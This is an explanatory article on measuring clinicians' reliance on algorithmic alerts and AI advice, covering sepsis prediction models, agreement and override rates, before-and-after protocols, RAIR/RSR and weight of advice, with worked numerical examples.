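# Measuring how much clinicians rely on algorithmic alerts and risk scores

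## How clinical alerts work and what relying on them means

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. An alert, its most intrusive form, is a message that appears when the patient's data meet a rule or a risk score crosses a threshold. The software can also put a score beside a patient's name on the ward list, mark a spot on an X-ray or write out a recommendation. All of these are advice that the clinician is free to ignore.

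Alerts often target sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, because early antibiotics and fluids save lives and the early signs vary widely between patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, by August 2025. Evaluations of such models usually start with the accuracy of the score, but a hospital using one also needs to know whether the alert changed what a clinician did for a given patient, and whether the change helped.

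### One sepsis alert, from data to outcome

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) described each step of an alert in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Every hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications. COMPOSER, a neural network, uses these to score the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the patient differs too much from those in its training data, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead. The team chose a threshold at which the model detects 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, about one in five alerts at that threshold were correct.

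A score above the threshold goes into the patient's record, and a message appears when a nurse has the chart open. The nurse can answer "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately", or can leave the chart without answering. Any of these answers silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. A physician who hears from the nurse may order cultures, antibiotics and fluids.

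An alert system can use more than one threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of the system in which a score above 0.75 triggers the message directly. A score between 0.50 and 0.75 triggers it only if a language model lists severe sepsis among its five most likely diagnoses and also finds reason to suspect a bacterial infection.

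A hospital can record nearly all of this with a time stamp: the input values, every hourly score (including those below the threshold), the message's appearance, the button the nurse pressed, the orders, the first dose and the discharge or death. It has no record of what the nurse and physician thought about the patient before the message appeared. The closest it has is the answer "workup in progress", which means somebody had already acted.

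Nurses promised to notify a physician in response to about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered. Boussina and colleagues estimated that an 80-year-old man with typical values would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". They suggest faster treatment as a plausible mechanism for lower mortality. But nurses presumably choose a response partly based on how ill the patient looks. In the same regression, patients with a workup already in progress received antibiotics less than an hour later than those whose nurses promised to notify a physician.

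Mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5% after the launch, compared with the 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) that a statistical model projected from earlier months. Boussina and colleagues translate this into 22 additional survivors, though even if that estimate is right, those patients cannot be individually identified. The study was not randomized, mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not examine the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

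Some systems also record the clinician's judgement of each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a sepsis alert that asks the physician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system therefore records an explicit opinion for most alerts, but clinicians form that opinion after seeing the alert.

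### What the accuracy figures describe

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. A flag for a patient with sepsis counts only if it came before onset. The counts for patients without sepsis follow from the specificity they report.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
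|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (650 of 1,049, or 62%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (27,070 of 30,902, or 87.6%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct (650 of 4,482, or 14.5%). The PPV is low mainly because sepsis is rare, so even a modest error rate among the 30,902 patients without it produces far more false flags than correct ones.

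The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on one threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For these stays it was 0.86, using one maximum score per stay. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions throughout the stay, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method keeps only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, so it ignores earlier false alarms in the same patients. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUC at four health systems that had tuned the model to their own patients, from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.86 per prediction over a four-hour horizon. Clinicians see alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction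 figures are closer to their experience.

These numbers measure the model's performance, not how clinicians respond to it. In the Boston hospitals the model ran silently, so the clinical teams saw none of its 4,482 flags. Its sensitivity would be 62% regardless of how many flags the staff would have followed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, only slightly above the 74% scored by physicians without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

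Once alerts go live, a model's measured accuracy depends partly on how clinicians respond to them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders therefore makes the patient more likely to be counted as a case, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy.

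### Reliance as a counterfactual

A clinician relies on advice in a given case if the decision they make with it, $D_1$, differs from the decision they would have made about the same patient without it, $D_0$. Timing is part of the decision, so giving the same antibiotic four hours earlier counts as a different decision. The unaided decision, $D_0$, usually goes unrecorded, so someone has to elicit it before the clinician sees the advice or estimate it from comparable cases.

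In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Either can occur without the other. An emergency physician with fifteen patients may doubt the sepsis score and still use it to decide whom to see next. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Questionnaires about future use don't measure reliance itself either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) treats "intended reliance", a stated willingness to rely on a system later, as a separate measure.

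Clinicians' accounts of their own independence are also weak evidence. The physicians Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS accepted that an alert might "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis", but they distinguished this from being swayed by it. Under the counterfactual definition, both count as reliance if they change the decision. A physician who orders blood cultures only because the alert brought sepsis to mind has relied on the alert, even while remaining fully in charge of the decision.

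Agreement means only that the final decision matches the advice ($D_1 = A$). In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had eight veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs, record which of 33 findings were present, and then look at an AI system's output. Their final answers matched the AI on 89% of findings, but they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing its output, so nearly all of that agreement existed beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first judgement already matches the advice. The advice may still have raised the clinician's confidence or ended the search for another cause, but the final decision doesn't show whether it did.

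Use is an even weaker sign of reliance. The 89% figure for TREWS measures how often clinicians opened the tool or answered its message. A physician can evaluate every alert within the hour and still treat every patient exactly as before.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is following advice that the clinician should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that the clinician should have followed. Ibrahim and colleagues link these terms to the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. In most experiments, whether the clinician should have followed the advice depends only on whether it was correct.

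Researchers disagree about whether the definition of reliance should include the unaided judgement. Suppose a physician and the software both miss a pneumonia, and the physician would have missed it without the software. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used a scheme that counts this as overreliance, because the final decision followed wrong advice. Ten others used a scheme that excludes the case, because the advice changed nothing. The two ratios in that scheme, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, use only cases where the first judgement and the advice differed. If reliance is a counterfactual, only this narrower scheme is consistent, but it requires $D_0$ for every case.

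*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* gives three tests for excessive reliance over a set of decisions, and they can produce different results. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician accepts 60 of its correct suggestions and all 20 of its wrong ones. Under one test, reliance is excessive if the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. Both are 80%, so this clinician's reliance is not excessive by that test. Under another, reliance is excessive if the clinician accepts wrong suggestions at a higher rate than correct ones, which this clinician does (100% against 75%). The remaining test compares how often the clinician accepted wrong suggestions after reaching the right answer alone with how often the clinician accepted correct suggestions after reaching a wrong answer alone. It can't be applied here because these counts don't include the clinician's initial answers.

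Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as over-relying on the output "instead of active information seeking and risk assessment". It can lead to errors of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician misses what the system did not flag. A physician makes an error of commission if an alert fires for a breathless patient with heart failure and no infection, and she orders antibiotics and a large volume of fluid that she would not otherwise have given. A nurse makes an error of omission if a feverish patient has no alert and he takes this as a reason not to call anyone. Human-factors researchers study the corresponding behaviours as compliance and reliance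 on silence. Sánchez found evidence for both kinds of error. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong or when the AI missed a cancer, though he notes that this evidence comes from smaller or non-randomized studies.

Omission is the harder error to see in a sepsis system because an alert can be absent for many reasons. With COMPOSER, an empty screen may mean a low score, an indeterminate score, a chart that nobody has opened, a quiet period after an earlier alert, or a patient whom staff have already started treating. With Epic's model, scores from the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan for this reason. Clinicians could not infer anything about those patients' risk from the absence of an alert.

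### Advice from the start, or after a first judgement

In a one-step (or concurrent) workflow, the clinician sees the case and the advice together. In a two-step (or sequential) workflow, the clinician records a provisional decision before seeing the advice and can then revise it. Only the two-step workflow provides an unaided judgement for each case, which is why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used it.

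Asking for that first judgement also affects how readers respond to the AI. Fogliato and colleagues gave another eleven radiologists the same images with the AI output visible from the start. These one-step readers reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the two-step readers. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the one-step readers were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The differences are small and the study had only 19 participants, but they all suggest that the AI influences people less once they have committed to an answer. A switching rate from a two-step experiment may therefore understate how much clinicians rely on a score on a ward where it is visible from the start.

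One-step data can still show influence through comparisons across cases or groups. The AI in this study displayed a flag once its confidence reached 60%. One-step readers reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, while two-step readers reported 25% and 40%. The larger increase among one-step readers suggests that the flag itself swayed them, but does not show which answers it changed.

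Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomized 70 physicians to use a customized GPT-4 either before or after working through diagnostic cases themselves. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, not a significant difference. The 75% baseline for physicians without AI came from the AI-second group's first answers, so the researchers could follow individual cases only in that group. Scores there for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. For the AI-first group, they could compare only averages. The trial also exposed a problem peculiar to conversational systems, whose advice may depend on the judgement it is supposed to test. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the chat, and the transcripts suggested that the model did not analyse the case independently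 first, although the designers had instructed it to.

A sepsis alert in a working hospital fits neither workflow neatly. The nurse who opens the chart may have examined the patient an hour ago or may never have met them, and no one asks for a provisional decision. The record does contain earlier orders, and Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures as the sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis themselves. In correctly flagged patients, the model's score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. An alert could have changed a decision during that interval, but the interval doesn't show that one did. Clinicians at all four sites were also receiving the alerts, so some of the orders counted as their own recognition may have been responses to the model.

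## What agreement, override and accuracy rates leave out

Most evaluations of clinical advice use three facts about each case: what the system advised ($A$), what the clinician finally decided ($D_1$), and what was right for the patient ($T$). Hospitals can often collect these without asking clinicians for anything extra, which probably explains much of their popularity. Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 studies because they measured appropriate reliance, and even among these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported agreement with the advice. The three facts don't include the clinician's unaided judgement ($D_0$), which limits what anyone can conclude from rates calculated from them.

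### What each rate can answer

Over $N$ cases, the definitions are

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{cases with } D_1 = A}{N} \qquad \text{aided accuracy} = \frac{\text{cases with } D_1 = T}{N}$$

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{alerts the clinician declined}}{\text{alerts shown}}$$

The agreement rate measures how often the clinician and the system reach the same conclusion. A hospital needs it to work out how many decisions would change if the software decided alone, or how many cases would need a second reader if every disagreement required one. But the rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. A systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. Zeltzer, Kugler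 and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, counted a match only when the diagnosis group, prescription, laboratory tests and referrals were all the same, and found agreement in 56.8% of 461 urgent-care visits. Physician reviewers rated the AI and the treating physician as equally good in 67.9% of those visits, so they must have rated the two equally good in some of the visits counted as mismatches.

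Agreement can also be high simply because nearly every patient gets the same treatment. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared emergency physicians with several AI systems on 100 patients. ChatGPT and the physicians agreed about starting beta-blockers, a common class of heart drug, in 90 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of coincidence:

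$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach if each recommended the drug at their usual rate, regardless of the patient. For beta-blockers kappa was −0.018, which implies a $p_e$ of about 90.2%, so the 90% agreement was no better than chance.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that a system influenced clinicians, because two competent people reading the same chart often reach the same answer independently. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* reports 87.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 between physicians and OneChoice, a system that recommends antibiotics for bloodstream infections, and presents this as evidence of strong alignment. It also reports that treatment changed in 62 of 90 cases. That is closer to a measure of reliance, but physicians often revise antibiotics as laboratory results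 arrive, with or without software.

The override rate covers only cases in which an alert fired. It measures how often an alert interrupted a clinician without leading to the recommended action, which is useful for estimating the burden of alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review that found override rates of 46% to 96% for medication alerts. A high rate may be appropriate if most of the alerts are wrong, though people usually interpret it as system failure. *Learning from Disagreement* instead treats each override as an expert's preference for a different action in that patient's situation. This only works if the clinician considered the recommendation, and a click on "dismiss" doesn't establish that. The override rate also doesn't measure how much an alert influenced the clinician. A physician may accept an alert for a drug she was already about to order, or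 override one and then re-examine the patient because of it.

Aided accuracy measures how good decisions are while the system is running. To show that the system improved them, an evaluator also needs the accuracy of comparable decisions made without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* therefore calls for a baseline of human decisions that the AI has not influenced. The evaluator also has to establish $T$ independently of both the clinician and the advice. The 84.2% figure for the virtual visits compares the AI's list with diagnoses chosen by clinicians who could see that list, so the review calls it concordance rather than accuracy.

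### Three clinicians with the same accuracy

Suppose three clinicians each make 200 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start treatment, and a system advises them on every one. The advice is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. Each clinician makes a first judgement, sees the advice, and makes a final decision. Because there are only two options, a clinician and the system give the same answer whenever both are wrong. The numbers in brackets are counts of cases in which the clinician switched to the advice.

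| First judgement | Advice | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 (20) | 10 (0) | 30 (30) |
| Right | Wrong | 20 (5) | 15 (0) | 20 (15) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 25 | 20 |

X starts with 150 correct judgements, gains 20 by switching to right advice and loses 5 by switching to wrong advice. Y starts with the same judgements as X but follows the advice much more readily. Z is a better diagnostician who starts with 165 correct judgements and never changes an answer.

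| Final result | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, advice right | 150 | 150 | 160 |
| Wrong, advice right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Right, advice wrong | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong, advice wrong | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Aided accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Agreement rate | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy of first judgements | 75% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Switch fraction | 25/50 (50%) | 0/25 (0%) | 45/50 (90%) |
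| Correct judgements lost | 5 | 0 | 15 |

X and Z have identical results in the first six rows. If each piece of advice were an alert that required an answer, they would also have the same override rate, 12.5%. But X relied on the advice in 25 cases and Z in none. If the system were switched off, X would make 15 fewer correct decisions and Z would make the same number as before. If an update made the advice worse, X's accuracy would probably fall while Z's stayed the same.

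Y also ends at 82.5%, having corrected 30 errors and abandoned 15 correct judgements. A clinician who started from the same judgements and always chose the right side in a disagreement would finish with 180 correct decisions, 15 more than either X or Y. X lost ten of those 15 by rejecting right advice, while Y lost all 15 by accepting wrong advice. Training X to defer more and Y to defer less might help both of them, but their accuracy is the same, so it doesn't show that they need different training.

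Losses like Y's also occur in real studies. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded clinicians' first diagnoses from images of the ear and their final diagnoses after AI support. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Aided accuracy reflects only the net gain of 338. The AI was clearly useful, but anyone trying to make it safer would want to examine those 46 cases. They can be found only because the researchers recorded the first diagnoses.

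### Why final decisions cannot identify reliance

The comparison between X and Z proves that the advice, the final decision and the truth in each case are not enough to determine how often a clinician relied on the advice. Suppose each clinician has a spreadsheet with one row per case and a column for each of these three items. Since the counts are the same, the cases can be chosen and ordered so that the two spreadsheets are identical in every cell. Any calculation then gives the same answer for both, whether it is an agreement rate, a kappa or the output of a machine-learning model. But X relied on the advice in 25 cases and Z in none, so no calculation can be right about both. Publishing the full case-level spreadsheet doesn't help if it lacks a column for the unaided judgement, and even two million cases in the same proportions would leave the same ambiguity.

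The final decisions do put a limit on the switch fraction if clinicians never move away from advice that they initially agreed with. Under that assumption, X's 25 final disagreements must have been disagreements from the start. Any number $s$ of the 175 final agreements, from none to all of them, could be switches. The switch fraction is therefore

$$\frac{s}{s+25}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 175$$

which can be anything from 0 to 87.5%. The upper limit is the agreement rate itself, and this holds for any set of counts. A low agreement rate therefore rules out frequent switching, but a high one is compatible with any amount, including none. Even this limit depends on an assumption that sometimes fails. In the ear study, 33 of the 46 lost diagnoses had matched the AI's at first, so clinicians abandoned a correct answer that the AI supported.

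Agreement rates can hide differences in how people use advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 people answer logic questions before and after seeing AI advice. On average, participants' final answers agreed with the advice 66.5% of the time, but they switched in only 45.3% of initial disagreements. On the first six questions, people who had underestimated their own scores agreed with the advice about as often as people who had estimated them accurately (70% and 69%). But when participants were first right and the advice was wrong, the underestimators kept their answer 67% of the time and the accurate estimators only 41%. The last two figures are rough because each person received wrong advice on only two of the six questions.

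Finding out what clinicians would have decided without the advice requires either a judgement recorded before they saw it or comparable decisions made without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes the first in its formal set-up. If clinicians are randomly assigned to see the advice or not, comparing the two groups can show that it changed decisions on average, but generally not which ones.

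### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

When clinicians can't see a system's output, they can agree with it without relying on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this kind of agreement in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation, but physicians saw them in only 140, chosen at random. The physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's main suggestion in 102 of these 140 consultations (73%) and in 66 of the 120 where the suggestions were hidden (55%).

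The comparison matters most when the AI was wrong. Physicians who could see a wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Without the hidden group, an evaluator might report a 57% overreliance rate. But physicians who couldn't see the wrong suggestion matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), which Cusacovich and colleagues call "error concordance". The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it is unclear whether showing wrong suggestions caused any additional errors. Cusacovich and colleagues nevertheless interpret a match in the visible group as adoption of the suggestion. Given the hidden group's rate, physicians would probably have made the same mistake in many of those 29 consultations without seeing the suggestion.

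People and software often make the same errors because the same cases mislead both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 human decisions. When one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the AI 53% of the time.

Their figures also allow an estimate of how much agreement comes from switching. People initially disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in another 13%. They switched to its answer in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second. Switches therefore account for about 10% of all cases ($0.21 \times 0.34 + 0.13 \times 0.20$) and raise agreement from about 66% to 76%, so roughly seven in every eight final agreements existed before the advice. The estimate is rough because the inputs are model estimates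 averaged over very different tasks, and the same people judged the same cases with and without the AI in only five of the datasets.

In ordinary care, evaluators may not know whether clinicians saw the advice. Physicians in the study by Zeltzer and colleagues had to scroll down to reach the AI's recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did. The 56.8% agreement rate could have occurred whether every physician read the recommendations carefully or none read them.

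Advice can also influence decisions that don't match it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first ran a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients whose clinicians had never seen its output. The model matched 67.6% of the clinicians' decisions about fluids and 90.5% of their decisions about vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of difficult written cases. Physicians chose the model's exact plan 8.0% of the time without AI and 26.8% of the time when they saw it as a single recommended treatment. Agreement was therefore much higher in the patient records, where clinicians could not have relied on the model, than in the experiment, where its advice affected their decisions.

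Some physicians in the experiment seem to have used a poor recommendation as a starting point. When the recommended plan was poor, the share choosing a plan one step away from it, such as a neighbouring dose, rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That increase was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the pattern for good recommendations, where the share fell. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. An agreement rate counts all of these choices as rejections. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided decisions, but this difference was not significant either. Always following the recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time.

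### Models that copy the clinician

A model can also agree with clinicians because it uses their decisions as inputs. Suppose a physician suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders blood cultures and a lactate test. At 14:15 the model recalculates the patient's risk using the new orders, and the score crosses the threshold. The physician gives antibiotics at 14:40, as she had already planned. Her orders triggered the alert, but the log shows a correct alert followed by treatment 25 minutes later, as if the alert had prompted the treatment. In the extreme case, a rule that recommended sepsis treatment whenever someone had ordered cultures would agree with clinicians almost all the time and be about as accurate as they are, without contributing anything.

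Clinicians' actions contain enough information to make this a practical problem. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographics, details available at admission and first-day charges. Without laboratory results or vital signs, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results for models that use the full record. A patient whose first-day charges include intensive care and several urgent scans is probably very ill, and the staff who ordered them already knew that.

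*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an early version of Epic's sepsis model. Its AUC was 0.62 using all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In a similar test of an updated version, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across sites. The drop varies between models, so hospitals have to check for it in each one. Its size doesn't directly measure how much a model's accuracy depends on clinicians' own judgment, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients and moments are tested.

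Standard checks for data leakage won't detect this copying. Leakage means using information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code entered days later. The culture order in the example was already in the record when the model used it, so using it was not leakage. Removing orders from the inputs may not be enough, because a worried team also measures vital signs more often, and a model can learn from that frequency. Experiments that replay old charts can have the same problem, because the advice may reflect suspicions that the original team had already acted on. Participants who follow that advice may do well, but a physician seeing a new patient before anyone has ordered a test would not have that help.

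## Comparing the judgement before and after advice

The before-and-after protocol uses the two-step workflow to measure reliance. The clinician records a decision, usually with a confidence rating, both before and after seeing the advice. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only supplies an opinion. The protocol adds the clinician's initial decision to the spreadsheet, which is the only column that distinguishes X from Z.

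### The eight possible sequences

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight sequences. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) names the four in which the first judgement and the advice differ. The letters in the last column stand for the numbers of errors corrected, corrections missed, judgements held and judgements lost.

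| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | $C$ |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | $M$ |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | $H$ |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | $L$ |
| Right | Right | Right | – | |
| Right | Right | Wrong | – | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | – | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | |

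Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four, in which the person agreed with the advice from the start. They doubt whether "reliance" describes what happened if the person then changes their answer. But most of the correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned in the ear study had matched the AI's, so these measures would not count most of the harm.

The four names also fit best when there are only two possible answers. With a longer list of diagnoses, the clinician and the software can be wrong in different ways. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia with the software's wrong diagnosis of heart failure has clearly relied on the software, and the patient's treatment may change, but the table shows only that the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis were all wrong.

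Research groups use different names for the same sequence of judgements. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compare three schemes in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. A clinician who corrects an error by following correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Anyone comparing overreliance rates across papers has to check which sequences each rate includes.

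### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

With two possible answers, all four standard measures come from the same four counts:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{C+L}{C+M+H+L} \qquad \text{accuracy under initial disagreement} = \frac{C+H}{C+M+H+L}$$

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{C}{C+M} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{H}{H+L}$$

The switch fraction measures how often the advice prevails in a disagreement, and accuracy under initial disagreement measures how often the right side prevails. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separate the disagreements in which the advice was right from those in which it was wrong. For the three clinicians of the previous section, the results are:

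| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| RAIR | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

X and Y have the same accuracy under initial disagreement, so that measure would not show that Y follows advice far too readily, but RAIR and RSR together do.

Neither ratio means much alone, because a clinician can reach a perfect RAIR by always switching and a perfect RSR by never switching. Schemmer and colleagues therefore report the two together as a point on a graph, which they call the appropriateness of reliance. It also helps to compare RAIR with $1-\text{RSR}$, the rate of switching to wrong advice. If they are equal, the clinician is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. X switches to right advice in 67% of cases and to wrong advice in 25%, a gap of 42 points. The gap is 25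 points for Y and zero for Z.

This check changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. About 200 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer, which was wrong for half of the reviews by design. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the RSR that people could recognize wrong advice. But an RSR of 72% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, about as often as they switched to right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. For a second group, the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. RAIR was higher in this group, at 39%, and RSR was similar, at about 69%, so participants switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice, but only by about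 eight percentage points.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a yes-or-no result, which is whether the person with advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. If nothing changes in the cases of initial agreement, the person with advice is more accurate than the AI exactly when $H > M$, and more accurate than the person alone exactly when $C > L$. The inequality that Schemmer and colleagues give as the test is equivalent to the first condition only. Z passes this test, having held 15 judgements and missed 10 corrections, even though the advice never changed Z's judgements. Z fails the verbal definition because Z is no more accurate with advice than without it.

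### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

Many clinical systems give a probability instead of a diagnosis, and the clinician's opinion may be a probability too. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees a score of 60% and revises her estimate to 30%. The weight is $(30-20)/(60-20) = 0.25$, so she moved a quarter of the way to the score. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had raised her estimate to 70%, beyond the score, the weight would be 1.25, and if she had lowered it to 15%, away from the score, the weight would be −0.125.

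The formula is undefined when the physician's first estimate equals the system's score, because the denominator is zero. It is unstable when the two are close. If her first estimate is 20%, the score is 22% and her final estimate is 26%, the weight is 3, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Excluding cases where the two are equal or close is reasonable, but it leaves out those in which the score mainly confirmed her first estimate.

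Some versions put absolute values around the numerator and denominator. *Under what influence*, a 2026 paper, defines the weight this way but also describes negative values as a sign that the user discarded the advice, even though this definition can't produce a negative weight. It gives the physician who moves away from the advice, from 20% to 15%, the same weight of 0.125 as one who moves toward it, from 20% to 25%.

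The probability scale also matters, especially for rare conditions. If a clinician first estimates a risk of 1%, sees a score of 10% and changes her estimate to 3%, the weight is 0.22, which seems small given that she tripled her estimate. Recalculated with log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the weight is 0.47. Both answers are valid, so an evaluator who compares a common condition with a rare one has to choose a scale beforehand.

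Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the revision was an improvement or changed the patient's care. The physician's move from 20% to 30% changed the treatment if she gives antibiotics above a 25% risk, but not if she gives them above 35%, although the weight is 0.25 in both cases. To measure reliance as a change in decision, the evaluator has to record what she would do before and after the advice, as well as her risk estimates.

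### Clinicians in six diagnostic settings

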